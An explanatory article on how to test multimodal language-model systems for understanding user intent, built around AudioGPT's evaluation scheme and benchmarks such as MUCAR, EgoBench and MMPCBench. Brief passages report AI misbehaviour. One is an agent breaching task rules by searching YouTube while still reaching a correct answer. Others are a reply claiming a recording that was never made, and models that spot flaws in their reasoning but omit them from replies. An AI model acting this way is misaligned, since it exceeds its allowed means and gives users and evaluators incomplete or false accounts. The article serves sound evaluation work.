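# How to evaluate multimodal language model systems for consistency, capability and robustness in understanding human intent

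## A language model that directs other models, and what there is to test

A multimodal language model system answers requests that involve more than text. Its inputs and outputs may include text, speech and other audio, images, and video, each of which is called a modality. Few systems handle every modality inside one model. More often, a language model called the orchestrator interprets the request, chooses which other models or programs to call, and writes the reply when their results come back. Anything the orchestrator can call is a tool, such as a speech recogniser, an image generator, a web search or a video-editing program. Ordinary code carries requests, files and results between the orchestrator and its tools. The orchestrator and this code together make up the orchestration layer.

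Such a system is hard to evaluate because several components contribute to the single reply the user sees. A poor reply may result from a wrongly transcribed word, a bad choice of tool, or a tool that did its job badly. It may also result from misreading the user's intent, meaning what the user wants done, including what their words leave unsaid. A mistake in one turn (one user message and the system's reply to it) can also show up two turns later.

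### How AudioGPT handles a request

*AudioGPT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) described an early system of this kind in unusual detail. It connected ChatGPT, which could then process only text, to a collection of specialised audio models. Training one model to do everything would have required recorded spoken dialogue, which is scarce and expensive to label, and a lot of computing power, whereas good models for the separate tasks already existed. The system could transcribe speech, remove background noise, produce sound effects from a description, sing from a score and animate a talking head.

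The authors write the reply as a function of two things:

$$r_n = \text{AudioGPT}(q_n, C), \qquad C = \{(q_1, r_1), \ldots, (q_{n-1}, r_{n-1})\}$$

Here $q_n$ is the user's new query, $r_n$ is the reply to it, and $C$ is the context, which holds every earlier query and its reply. One of the published sample dialogues shows why $C$ is needed. A user asks for a background sound with birds singing and people speaking, and receives a file. The user then asks for a caption "based on the audio" without naming a file. AudioGPT needs the context to identify the recording, and it captions the file from the previous turn.

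Between $q_n$ and $r_n$ lie four stages.

1. *Modality transformation.* The system separates the user's instruction from any attached files. If the user spoke the instruction, a speech recogniser turns it into text. A typed instruction passes through unchanged, and so do the files.
2. *Task analysis.* The system sorts the request into a family according to what goes in and what should come out: audio to text, text to audio, image to audio and so on. The language model then names one specialised model and the arguments to give it. The arguments can include files from earlier turns.
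3. *Model assignment.* The code passes the files and arguments to the chosen model and runs it.
4. *Response generation.* The language model combines the instruction, the context and the result into a reply. For a generated sound, the user gets the audio file and a picture of its waveform.

The equations for these stages cover one call to one specialised model. A request that needs several models must go through task analysis and model assignment more than once, with the output of one call used as the input to the next.

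### One request and four places to fail

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a family dinner and says aloud, "Turn this into a short message for my grandmother and read it out in Spanish." The correct plan has four steps: caption the photograph, write a message from the caption, translate the message, and speak the translation. (AudioGPT could not have done this in 2023, since none of its tools captions photographs, but its stages fit the request well.)

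The request leaves much unstated. "This" is the photograph and "it" is the message, so the user wants the message read aloud, not the caption. The message should address the grandmother and sound as if a grandchild wrote it. AudioGPT can get this wrong at each of its stages.

| Stage | What should happen | One possible failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Converting speech to text | The transcript matches what the user said | The recogniser writes "from my grandmother" instead of "for my grandmother", and the message comes out in the wrong person's voice |
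| Analysing the task | The plan is caption, write, translate, speak | The orchestrator leaves out the writing step, and the recording is a Spanish description of seven people at a table |
| Assigning a model | Each step goes to a suitable tool with the right settings | The orchestrator sends the Spanish text to an English voice, which mangles the pronunciation |
| Writing the reply | The reply matches what the tools produced | The speech tool returns an error, and the reply announces a recording that does not exist |

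A user who speaks no Spanish might not notice the first two failures until the grandmother calls. The missing recording is easier to catch if somebody looks for the file. Similarly, OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends verifying that spoken confirmations match completed actions.

Some failures come from the models the orchestrator calls rather than from the orchestrator itself. If the captioning model mistakes a lasagne for a birthday cake, the system will congratulate the grandmother on a birthday even if the orchestrator's plan is flawless.

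### What has changed since 2023

AudioGPT's orchestrator processed only text, so anything in a recording had to reach it as words or labels from another model. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) class AudioGPT as a cascaded system, a pipeline of separate models, and contrast it with end-to-end models that take in audio directly. They argue for the end-to-end design on the grounds that a transcript drops the melody of speech, the emotion, the speaker's identity and the background noise, and that an error early in a pipeline affects every later stage. In their own tests, however, a speech recogniser joined to a text-only language model beat an October 2024 version of GPT-4o on some tasks, such as classifying speech sounds, where the written words hold enough information.

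Many models now take in several modalities directly. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and only text as output. OpenAI's page for *GPT-6 Astra*, one of its 2026 flagships, lists text and images as inputs and only text as output. The tools that model can call include image generation and a code interpreter. These models still have to call a tool or another model to create or change an artifact (a file such as an image, a recording or a slide deck). As of November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index had separate entries for images (Nano Banana 2.1), speech (Gemini 3.8 Audio) and music (Lyria 3.5) alongside the general model Gemini 4 Argon.

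Video is the exception so far, because its generation has moved inside the main model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that takes in text, images, audio and video, and makes and edits video through conversation. The same may well happen for other modalities.

OpenAI offers developers three designs for spoken conversation. The first is the older pipeline used by AudioGPT, which runs speech recognition, a text agent and speech synthesis in sequence; the example code uses GPT-6.2 Astra as the text agent. The second uses a single model that takes in speech, calls tools and answers in speech. In the third and newest, a model named GPT-Live handles the conversation and can listen and speak at the same time, while a separate backend model does the reasoning and calls the tools. The pipeline helps with testing because a developer can inspect the text passed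 between stages. If a single model takes in the dinner photograph and the spoken request directly, there may be no caption or transcript to check, and a tester has to infer from the final message whether the model interpreted both correctly.

Direct input also produces better results on some tasks but not others. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares models that load whole recordings and videos into their context with agents that accept only text and images. These agents find the media files in a workspace and use tools to extract transcripts and still frames. On OmniGAIA, a set of multi-step questions about audio, images and video, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% as an agent of this kind, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.1% with direct input. Gemini did better on the first level of SocialOmni, a test of social perception in video,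 where it scored 90.0% and the best agent scored 75.0%. It also did better on the long videos of LVOmniBench, with 69.0% to the best agent's 58.0%.

GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% on OmniGAIA only at its highest reasoning setting. One setting lower, it scored 61.4%, below Gemini, so the extra computation may explain the win as well as the design does. When the researchers cut off the agent's direct access to images at that lower setting, the score rose slightly, to 64.4%. Many of the questions evidently do not require looking at anything.

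*Omni-Workspace* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of 18 models on 380 tasks. Each task supplies a folder of mixed media and asks for a finished file. The best model with direct audio input, Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 65.93 out of 100, and the best model that relied on a speech recogniser, Qwen3.7-Plus, averaged 64.78. A gap of about one point is hard to interpret, especially because the parts that simple rules could not score were judged by Qwen3.7-Max, a model closely related to Qwen3.7-Plus. The differences by type of task are more informative. Models with direct audio input did better where the answer lay in music, timbre or environmental sound. When the researchers removed Qwen3.6-Plus's other means of audio analysis and left it only transcripts, it lost 13.38 points on tasks that require matching words to speakers.

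Neither comparison includes Gemini 4 or the GPT-6 models, so the scores are already dated. The pattern across task types seems more likely to last, because a transcript leaves out the same information whichever model reads it.

Producing media was much harder than answering questions about it. Chen and colleagues also wrote 50 tasks that involve processing and editing media, and the strongest agent they tried, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 24% on them.

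The orchestration layer can matter as much as the model inside it. *Omni-IO Skills* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90 multimodal cases. Alone, the models could accept the inputs of 40.00% and 38.89% of the cases. With an added layer of tools, written procedures and a register of files, both could accept all of them without retraining. The main quality score for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 26.99 to 74.94. Most of that rise came from accepting more cases, since those it could not accept had counted as zero and it had already averaged 67.49 on the others. Still, the two systems built on the same model performed very differently, and a buyer would have learned little about either from a score for GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

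Evaluators therefore want the trajectory as well as the final answer. The trajectory is the full record of a run, with every message, tool call and tool result in order. In one trajectory that Chen and colleagues annotated, the agent had to work out the distance between a place on a campus sign and a place mentioned in an audio guide. Its first speech recogniser returned nothing intelligible. The agent then tried to look the clip up on YouTube, which the annotators marked as a breach of the rules, and finally installed a better recogniser and found the name. Its answer, 169 kilometres, was correct, so a scorer who checked only the number would have given full marks and missed the breach.

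### Consistency, capability and robustness

Huang and colleagues proposed to evaluate systems like theirs under three headings, which they defined as follows.

- *Consistency* measures whether the language model properly understands the user's intention and assigns specialised models in a way "closely aligned with human cognition and problem-solving".
- *Capability* measures how well the specialised models themselves handle complex audio tasks, both understanding and generating, without prior examples of the task.
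- *Robustness* measures how well the language model deals with special cases, such as a request for which it has no tool.

In the dinner request, consistency concerns the plan, that is, whether the orchestrator identified that the user wanted a message and called the right tools. Capability concerns the caption and the Spanish voice. Robustness concerns what the user gets when the speech tool fails.

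The AudioGPT paper outlines how to test consistency and robustness with human ratings, and capability with standard metrics for the audio models, but it reports no scores for any of the three. It describes its experiments as "designed more for demonstration" and shows a set of sample dialogues. The two-page version that Huang, Li and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024 keeps the three headings, includes one dialogue and also has no scores. In both abstracts, they write that they "test AudioGPT in terms of consistency, capability, and robustness", so someone who reads only the abstract could easily believe that results exist.

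The scheme is a sound way to find the source of a failure, because it separates a bad plan from a bad tool, and the two need different repairs. It still works after the change in architecture if testers apply it to functions instead of components. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, takes that approach on the grounds that one model may serve several functions or share a function with other models.

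The scheme has two weaknesses. Its definition of consistency combines understanding the request with choosing the tools, though a system can do the first well and the second badly. It also has no heading for whether the system completed the whole job. A system could produce a sensible plan, an accurate caption and a pleasant voice, but still send the grandmother a recording of the untranslated draft. The survey found a related gap in newer work, where only 3 of 64 benchmarks explicitly assess whether an agent verifies the outcome of its own actions.

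### Four senses of "consistency"

Researchers also use "consistency" for several properties that AudioGPT's definition does not include. The formula $r_n = \text{AudioGPT}(q_n, C)$ helps distinguish them.

AudioGPT defines consistency as agreement between the reply and the user's intent. The formula does not include that intent, so a tester has to get it from a person or write it down beforehand.

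A system is consistent across runs if the same $q_n$ and $C$ lead to equally good results each time. It fails this test if, given the same $q_n$ and $C$, it sends the grandmother a warm message on Monday and a list of the people at the table on Tuesday.

A test of cross-modal consistency changes the form of $q_n$ but keeps its content. The user types the request instead of speaking it, or replaces the photograph of the dinner with a written description, and the message should contain the same information.

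Agreement between turns means that the output stays consistent with earlier turns as $C$ grows. For example, if the user adds "make it shorter", the new version should still be in Spanish, address the grandmother and have the same people at the table.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. One that always reads out a caption is perfectly consistent from run to run but fails the user's intent every time. Two runs that word the message differently may both give exactly what the user wanted, so a test that requires identical text would wrongly penalise the system. AudioGPT's rating procedure measures only how well a reply matches the user's intent. It includes reworded versions of the same request, but the raters judge each reply on its own and never compare two.

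## Testing whether the system reads the user's intent

A tester can see the user's words, the attached files and what the system did with them, but not what the user wanted. Every test of intent therefore compares the system's behaviour with a stand-in for the user's intent, and two tests with different stand-ins can give the same system very different scores.

Four stand-ins are common. In the earlier example, a user sends a photograph of a family dinner and asks for a short message to a grandmother, read aloud in Spanish.

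| Stand-in | How it would test the dinner request | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rater's opinion | A stranger reads the request, hears the recording and rates the match | The rater has to guess the intent too |
| A task label | The tester writes down "caption, write, translate, speak" and checks whether the system chose those tasks | The label leaves out details, such as who the message is from |
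| A hidden goal | The tester fixes the goal, a person or a simulated user (a language model playing the user) makes the request, and the tester compares the result with the goal | A sensible result that the tester did not foresee counts as wrong |
| Paired cases | The same words arrive with two photographs that call for different messages | It covers only requests whose meaning a picture can settle |

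Raters are the most flexible option because they can judge a reply to any request, even one nobody planned for. With the other three options, the tester settles the right answer before the system replies, so a wrong reply can't score well just because it is fluent. The drawback is that the tester decides the answer instead of the user. Testers write hidden goals precisely, but the user with the photograph may not have decided how long the message should be.

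### AudioGPT's rating procedure

The consistency test that Huang and colleagues outlined for AudioGPT relies on raters. It has three steps.

1. People write prompts for each task and attach the task's name. "Please generate a voice from text", for example, goes with "Text to Speech".
2. A language model rewords each prompt several times, to imitate the variety of real users.
3. AudioGPT answers the prompts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, see a prompt with its reply and answer the question "Does the response closely align with human cognition and intention faithfully?"

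The workers have three verbal options, "completely", "mostly" and "somewhat", on a scale that runs from 20 to 100 and has five levels.

| Score | Label | What the rater notices | Option that seems to fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Completely inconsistent | A very annoying, objectionable mismatch | None |
| 40 | Mostly inconsistent | An annoying mismatch, but not an objectionable one | None |
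| 60 | Somewhat consistent | A slightly annoying mismatch | "Somewhat" |
| 80 | Mostly consistent | A barely noticeable mismatch | "Mostly" |
| 100 | Completely consistent | Nothing | "Completely" |

The three options do not match the five levels, and the paper does not explain how an option becomes a score. If raters can choose only the three options, which correspond to 60, 80 and 100, they cannot report that the system got the request wrong, so a system that misread every request could average 60. If raters are supposed to use all five levels, the labels are ambiguous because "completely" and "mostly" each appear in two of them.

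The definitions are also based on annoyance. They resemble the scales engineers use to rate distortion in sound and pictures, where a listener compares a degraded recording with the original, but AudioGPT's raters have no original. A rater might find a crackling recording of the right message more annoying than a clear recording of the wrong one. Worse, any mismatch the rater doesn't notice scores 100, so a rater who speaks no Spanish could give full marks to a recording that describes seven people at a table.

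Even a well-built scale would give a single number for several possible faults. A score of 40 for the dinner recording would not show whether the system misread the request or a tool failed, because the rater sees only the prompt and the reply. The scoring step does not use the task names from the first step, although a tester could use them to check whether the orchestrator chose text-to-speech, however bad the result sounded.

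Most of the prompts practically name the task, so they leave little to infer. Rewording them adds variety but can also change the meaning. One published rewording adds a request for "natural-sounding" speech. Another is a request to transform "your written words", which, taken literally, means the system's own words. Someone should check that the rewordings make the same request before comparing how often the system succeeds on each.

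### The same words beside different pictures

Paired cases don't require a rater. *MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) includes an item with the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat." The sentence means that the bird is hungry when it appears with a picture of a live chicken, and that dinner is ready when it appears with a picture of a cooked one. The tester asks the same question about both pictures, and the correct answers differ.

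The usual way to score such a test is to count correct answers, but MUCAR also counts groups of items that share a sentence:

$$\text{Acc}_q = \frac{1}{n_q}\sum_{k}\sum_{i} e_{ki}, \qquad \text{Acc}_p = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{k}\prod_{i} e_{ki}$$

Here $e_{ki}$ is 1 if the model answers item $i$ of group $k$ correctly and 0 otherwise, $n_q$ is the number of items, and $n_p$ is the number of groups. A model that ignores the pictures and always picks the same reading gets one item right in each pair, so its $\text{Acc}_q$ is 50%, which looks like partial understanding. However, its $\text{Acc}_p$ is zero because one wrong answer makes the pair's product zero.

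*MMA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on pairs of this kind. The models answered both halves of a pair correctly 53.22% of the time, compared with 88.97% for people. They did best when a single word had two meanings and worst when the grammar was ambiguous. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 78.9%. In an earlier version of *MMA*, with 261 questions and 24 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 74.32%. Both versions report the same 53.22%, so the published figure may not include the model added later. The leading models date from 2024 and early 2025, so all of these scores are out of date.

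MUCAR is larger, with 1,278 items in Chinese, English and Malay, and its scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. GPT-4o answered 60.13% of the items correctly but only 34.96% of the groups. Adding deliberately confusing answer options lowered these scores to 44.51% and 23.92%. The 19 models tested are also old, and small differences between their scores mean little because the paper's text and results table give different overall scores (67.03% and 63.32% for the best model).

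The researchers also checked that the items need the picture. Without it, LLaVA-OneVision's score fell from 63.84% to zero and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 50.72% to 3.42%. Those scores are far below what guessing would give, so the models had presumably switched to the confusing options. Removing the sentence and keeping the picture had a similar effect.

In 372 of the items, the sentence and the picture are both ambiguous, and the meaning is clear only when they are combined. For example, "My wife and I met a couple on the boat" leaves open who was on the boat, and a picture may leave open which woman is the wife. GPT-4o got 21.65% of these groups right. These items are probably the closest to ordinary use, where people often write a request hastily and attach a photograph that wasn't taken to illustrate it.

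Users also hint at what they want, and *VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models understand indirect remarks, such as "this is a disaster!" from someone who wants a room tidied. Each of the 1,677 items pairs a scene from a film, an online video or a wearable camera with a remark addressed to someone in it. The model chooses among four interpretations of what the speaker wants. In one item, two of the options are that the speaker wants a sedan moved because it is in a disabled parking space, or because it blocks a fire hydrant. The model can tell which reason is correct only from the picture.

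The wrong options in VAGUE help diagnose errors because each represents a different mistake. One fits the remark but belongs to another scene, one takes the remark literally, and one has the right kind of request but names an object that is not in the picture. On a sample of 400 items, people scored 94% and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 72.3%. In its 111 errors, that model chose the literal option 60 times, the option from another scene 39 times and the option with the missing object 12 times, which suggests that most of its errors came from misinterpreting the remark rather than the scene.

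Raw scores on VAGUE should be read with caution because the wording of the answer options gives a good deal away. GPT-4o scored 46.4% on the film and online-video scenes without seeing them, when guessing would give 25%. Its gain from seeing the picture, 18.7 points, is a more useful measure. It gained more, 23.1 points, from a short caption it had written itself, and Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to mistakes in visual perception. The intents in the answer key also didn't come from real speakers. GPT-4o wrote a direct request for each picture and then several indirect versions, and people kept the good ones. The best evidence for the key is that other people agreed with it 94% of the time.

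Newer models do better on some kinds of ambiguity. *LaViSA* (2026) tests models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on sentences whose structure is ambiguous. On the stricter of its two scores, which seems to count a sentence only if the model gets every reading right, both models scored between 88% and 94% on ambiguous verb phrases and prepositional phrases. They did much worse when the ambiguity came from leaving words out (37% for GPT-5.2 and 67% for Gemini) or from joining things with "and" (31% and 60%), as in "old men and women", where the women may or may not be old. People often leave words out when they talk to an assistant, so these weaknesses matter more than their small share of a benchmark suggests.

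*TRIAD* (2026) extends the method to sound. Each item is designed to require the text, image and audio together, because a model can appear to solve a multimodal task while relying on only one of them.

### A goal that only the user knows

All of these tests check only whether a system understands what somebody meant. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can act on what it understood. Its 1,590 tasks use first-person videos of 10 to 30 seconds, set in restaurants, kitchens, shops, warehouses and homes. The user refers to things in the video, and the system has tools for searching and changing a database. In one instruction, the user points out a wine and says that if it costs more than $100, the system should put the cheapest sweet wine from the same place in the user's cart.

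To carry out that instruction, the system must identify the bottle in the video and use its tools to look up details that the video does not show. If it identifies the wrong bottle, it can buy the wrong wine even when it does every other step correctly.

A simulated user knows the goal and reveals it in conversation. Earlier tests with simulated users, such as τ-bench, used only text. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of test environments, describes UserBench as a related test in which the user's preferences emerge gradually. In EgoBench, one model writes the simulated user's next message, another checks it against the user's role and goal, and a third keeps a summary of progress.

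Two people independently worked out the set of tool calls $\tau^*$ that each task requires, and agreed on 96.92% of the tasks. The system passes on process if its calls $\tau$ include all the required ones ($\tau^* \subseteq \tau$). It passes on result if the database ends up in the same state as it would after the required calls. The main score, joint success, requires passing on both.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of eight models, with an average joint success of 34.95%. The next table shows its percentage scores in the test's three modes. In the hard conversations, the user may be impatient, mention irrelevant things or walk away. In the last mode, the user gives all the requirements in one message.

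| Mode | Share of required calls made | Tasks with all required calls | Tasks with correct final database | Joint success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy conversation | 71.35 | 47.08 | 40.86 | 36.21 |
| Hard conversation | 66.01 | 40.84 | 30.92 | 27.03 |
| All in one message | 66.43 | 43.82 | 52.65 | 41.60 |

The gaps between the columns show why both parts are useful. In easy conversations, Gemini made every required call in 47.08% of tasks. That includes about 11% of all tasks in which it still left the database wrong, for instance by making a change the user had not asked for. When everything was in one message, it reached the correct state in 11% of tasks without making every required call. Some of those may be lucky guesses, since a system that never checks the price of the wine will sometimes choose the right branch. Others may be legitimate shortcuts that the annotators did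 not foresee.

The most valuable part of EgoBench for testing intent is its breakdown of failures. The annotators recorded which details in each video matter, so Liu, Niu and colleagues can separate misunderstood references from faulty logic, made-up content, badly formed tool calls and changes nobody requested. Misunderstood references and faulty logic account for most failures. Success also varied widely by setting, averaging 22.86% in homes and 9.05% in restaurants, where menus are dense and many dishes look alike.

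Conversation can hide a system's misreading of a request. Qwen3.6-Plus succeeded in 24.84% of tasks in easy conversations but in only 8.30% when it received all the requirements at once. The researchers attribute this partly to help from the simulated user, who does some of the planning by presenting one requirement at a time and objects when the system offers a bitter wine instead of a sweet one. This help is realistic, and a good system should use such corrections. But a tester who wants to know whether the system understood the request the first time has to score its interpretation before the user corrects it.

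EgoBench also covers only part of intent. Once the system has found the right bottle, the instruction is complete and explicit, so the system doesn't have to infer an unstated wish, such as that a message to a grandmother should sound affectionate.

### The wishes of crowds and of people in pictures

Two other benchmarks use "intent" to mean something different. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *CONSINTBENCH*, collected more than 1,400 online discussions of consumer products, with about 200 comments each. A model reads a discussion and writes a questionnaire, with answers, that sums up what those consumers want. The researchers arrange the comments in a tree with five levels: how people use the product, its features, their feelings about it, comparisons with competitors, and hoped-for improvements. They then measure how much of each level the questionnaire covers.

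This measures depth, which the other tests do not. GPT-5 covered 25.81% of the second level, 3.49% of the fourth and 0.06% of the fifth. None of the 20 models tested exceeded 0.07% on the fifth level, so that level cannot be used to rank them. The low scores may be partly due to the way the test matches questions to the tree. The results also show that covering many wishes is different from getting them right. GPT-5 and o3 scored almost the same for breadth (53.48 and 52.73), but o3 scored 80.35 for correctness and GPT-5 scored 62.65.

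ConsintBench has no images, tools or individual requests. Its correct answer is the majority view in the discussion, which suits a company planning its next product. This standard works less well for the user with the dinner photograph, because a message that most grandchildren would like may be wrong for this one.

*Human-MME* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) has 19,945 questions in eight categories, one of which tests whether a model can tell what a person in a photograph intends to do. That skill can help a model respond to a user's request. For example, a good caption of the dinner might depend on recognizing that an uncle is about to make a toast. But a model could identify the uncle's intention correctly and still write a caption when the user wanted a message.

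The answer key may also favour one of the models it is used to score. Qwen2.5-VL-72B drafted a description of each person's behaviour and likely intentions, and Qwen3 turned it into the final text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B then came first on intention among the 17 models tested. The researchers used a second model to reduce this kind of bias, and experts reviewed and corrected the labels. But the two models come from the same family, so the lead is hard to trust.

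### Scoring the reading before any tool runs

Most of these tests assess the system's understanding of intent from an answer or a finished result. A more direct method is to have the system state its interpretation, and to save that statement before allowing it to call tools. For the dinner request, a good statement would describe a short recorded message in Spanish to the grandmother from her grandchild, based on the photograph. The tester compares each element with a list written in advance. The tester should not hear the recording, since a beautiful voice might make the interpretation seem better than it was.

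Some existing systems already clarify the user's intent in a separate step. In *Prism* (2026), this step comes before an agent splits the task into parts and calls tools. The evaluation counts unnecessary parts and tool calls and rates how faithful the output is, so its measures depend on the agent as well as on how the system reads the user's intent. *IntentLens* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. Its system recommends places from a photograph and a vague request, such as "something with this kind of vibe" but cheaper, and writes out a clarified request before ranking the candidates.

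During training, Chen, Fang and colleagues compare three rankings: one based on the clarified request and the evidence the system's tools found, one based on the clarified request alone, and one based on the user's original words. Tool use gets full credit only if the first ranking is better than both of the others. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) similarly uses different test settings for agents that work with images, to separate the effect of writing a tool call from the effect of its result.

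A tester can apply the same idea to intent by running each task twice. In the first run, the system acts on its own interpretation and succeeds at a rate $S_{\text{own}}$. In the second, the tester replaces that interpretation with the correct one, and the system succeeds at a rate $S_{\text{ref}}$. Then

$$1 - S_{\text{own}} = (S_{\text{ref}} - S_{\text{own}}) + (1 - S_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term on the right is the loss from misreading the user's intent, and the second is the loss that remains when the system reads it correctly. If a system succeeds in 50% of tasks on its own and in 70% when given the correct interpretation, misreading accounts for 20 points of the loss, which better tools would not recover, and execution accounts for the other 30.

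An orchestrator that processes only text cannot interpret a photograph until another model has captioned it. IntentLens similarly writes its clarified request only after its tools have examined the image and the user's history. The tester can allow tools that only read data and block those that create or change something. A wrong caption may then cause a wrong interpretation, so the record should also include the caption.

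The statement may also differ from what the system does next. For example, the system might state that the user wants a Spanish recording and then send English text to the speech tool. The tester should compare the statement with the first tool calls and count a mismatch separately, because the system described the request correctly but didn't follow its description.

Asking a system to state its interpretation can also improve that interpretation. When Wang, Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the ambiguity and gather evidence before answering, its score on MUCAR's groups rose from 32.35% to 44.87%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning had lowered the original score to 28.57%. If a system states its interpretation during the test but not in daily use, the test may overstate how well it performs in daily use. The tester should therefore run some tasks without asking for the interpretation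 and measure the difference.

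## Testing whether the system asks when a request is unclear

A request and its attachments sometimes allow more than one interpretation. If the user says "mention his new job" and the dinner photograph shows three men, the best reply may be to ask which man the user means. A test that scores only the final message can miss a failure to ask, because a system that guesses will sometimes pick the right man.

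### Four kinds of flawed request

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 654 picture-instruction pairs for *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Each instruction sounds normal but has a flaw that is apparent only from the picture. The flaws fall into four categories.

| Flaw | Pairs | Example from the study | Version for the dinner photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something is missing | 142 | Describe the frying pan on a stove that has no pan | "Mention the birthday cake", but there is no cake |
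| Several things fit | 82 | Put away "the computer" when the desk has several | "Mention his new job", with three men at the table |
| Facts contradict each other | 272 | Find the brand of a lipstick on a page that gives two brands | "Say how old Grandpa is", when the cake says 70 and a banner says 75 |
| The task is impossible | 158 | Move a sofa through a doorway that is too narrow | Read out news from all seven people in three seconds |

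A request may also lack a detail that no picture could supply. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) includes the example of a driver who asks whether the left lane is allowed, which depends on the country. In the dinner request, the user doesn't say whether the message comes from one grandchild or the whole family. Some requests are impossible only because the system has no suitable tool, and AudioGPT's scheme counts those under robustness.

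### Allowed to ask and required to ask

Yan and colleagues tested six models in several settings. In the first, plain setting, the model received only the picture and the instruction. A model judge (a language model that scores another system's output) gave a point if the reply pointed out the flaw. In the second setting, the model could either ask one question or answer. In the third, it had to ask a question first.

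The score for the second setting combines two kinds of reply:

$$\text{Acc} = Q \cdot \text{Acc}_Q + A \cdot \text{Acc}_A$$

Here $Q$ is the share of requests on which the model asked a question, and $\text{Acc}_Q$ is the share of those questions that concerned the flaw. $A$ is the share of requests it answered directly, and $\text{Acc}_A$ is the share of those answers that mentioned the flaw. For GPT-4o, the score is 0.5237 × 0.9736 + 0.4732 × 0.1521, or about 58%. When the model must ask, $Q$ is 1 and $A$ is 0, so the score equals $\text{Acc}_Q$.

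| Model | Plain score | How often it asked when allowed | Relevant questions when allowed | Score when allowed to ask | Score when required to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 31.49 | 13.76 | 98.88 | 32.75 | 94.62 |
| GPT-4o | 35.37 | 52.37 | 97.36 | 58.19 | 96.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.47 | 58.25 | 85.03 | 53.36 | 62.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.24 | 64.06 | 39.40 | 25.24 | 49.71 |
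| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.49 | 91.13 | 87.89 | 80.25 | 66.87 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | 16.66 | 15.74 | 36.78 | 11.50 | 46.85 |

Comparing the last two columns helps show whether a model can't ask about the flaw or just tends not to. When o3 had to ask a question, almost 95% of its questions concerned the flaw, but when it had the choice, it asked about only 14% of the requests, so its main problem was that it tended not to ask. Phi-3.5-Vision also rarely asked when it had the choice, but more than half of its questions missed the flaw even when it had to ask, so it lacked the ability as well.

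The setting that requires models to ask a question probably overstates their ability, because the order to ask hints that something is unclear. It measures whether a model can find a flaw once it knows to look for one. The researchers also asked the models yes-or-no questions about the issue, such as whether several objects fit the instruction. On these questions, o3 scored 83.48% and GPT-4o 65.08%. However, all the items in a category have the same correct answer, so a model can score well in that category by favouring that answer. Qwen2.5-VL scored 96.47% on missing objects, where the answer is always "no", and 3.30% on contradictions, where it is always "yes".

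GPT-4o's results on contradictions are hard to reconcile. It recognised only 28.67% of them when asked directly, yet its score of 96.32% in the required setting means that it asked a relevant question about at least 91% of them. The judge may have been too generous. Its prompt named the type of flaw and included the instruction and the model's question, but not the picture, so a question that merely touched on the right subject could earn the point. The scoring also doesn't check whether the model would use the reply well. Conversations that continue after the question can test this, and ToolTurns, for example, has deliberately vague first requests.

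Models still tend not to ask for clarification. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a text-only study, two people each read 100 queries with important details removed and chose to ask about at least 96% of them. Qwen3.5-27B, when not instructed to ask, did so about 2% of the time.

### Flaws that the model notices but does not mention

A model can also notice a flaw while reasoning but leave it out of its reply. When Yan and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its reasoning mentioned the flaw in 40.9% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 17.7%.

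Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *MMPCBench*, with 14 models and 3,146 flawed inputs. They took existing exam-style questions in nine subjects and made the wording vague, added a contradiction, blurred part of the picture or replaced the picture with an unrelated one. One question is about the base of the skull, but its picture is a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 answered it confidently, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch and asked for clarification.

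A reply counts as noticing the flaw only if it explicitly says that something is wrong. Three model judges then rate the diagnosis and the proposed remedy. On average, the models noticed 33.2% of the flaws. Qwen3-VL-235B did best, with 60.0%. The best of the larger commercial models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 40.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro, with 37.4%. GPT-5.1 noticed only 31.7%, but its diagnoses and remedies received the highest ratings.

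How often the model noticed a flaw depended heavily on the type of flaw. GPT-5.1 noticed 89.1% of the questions that nobody could answer from the material, but only 5.4% of the ambiguous ones and 0.4% of the contradictions between two pictures. An average over all types is therefore a poor measure of how a model handles ambiguous requests, which most need a clarifying question. The models tested did not include the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models, which may do better.

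For five models, the researchers scored the reasoning separately from the reply. On average, the reasoning identified the flaw in 47% of cases and the reply in 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies left out 28% of the flaws identified in its reasoning, and Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision's left out 68%. A tester who can read the reasoning should score both, because better vision will not help a model that identifies a flaw but doesn't mention it in its reply.

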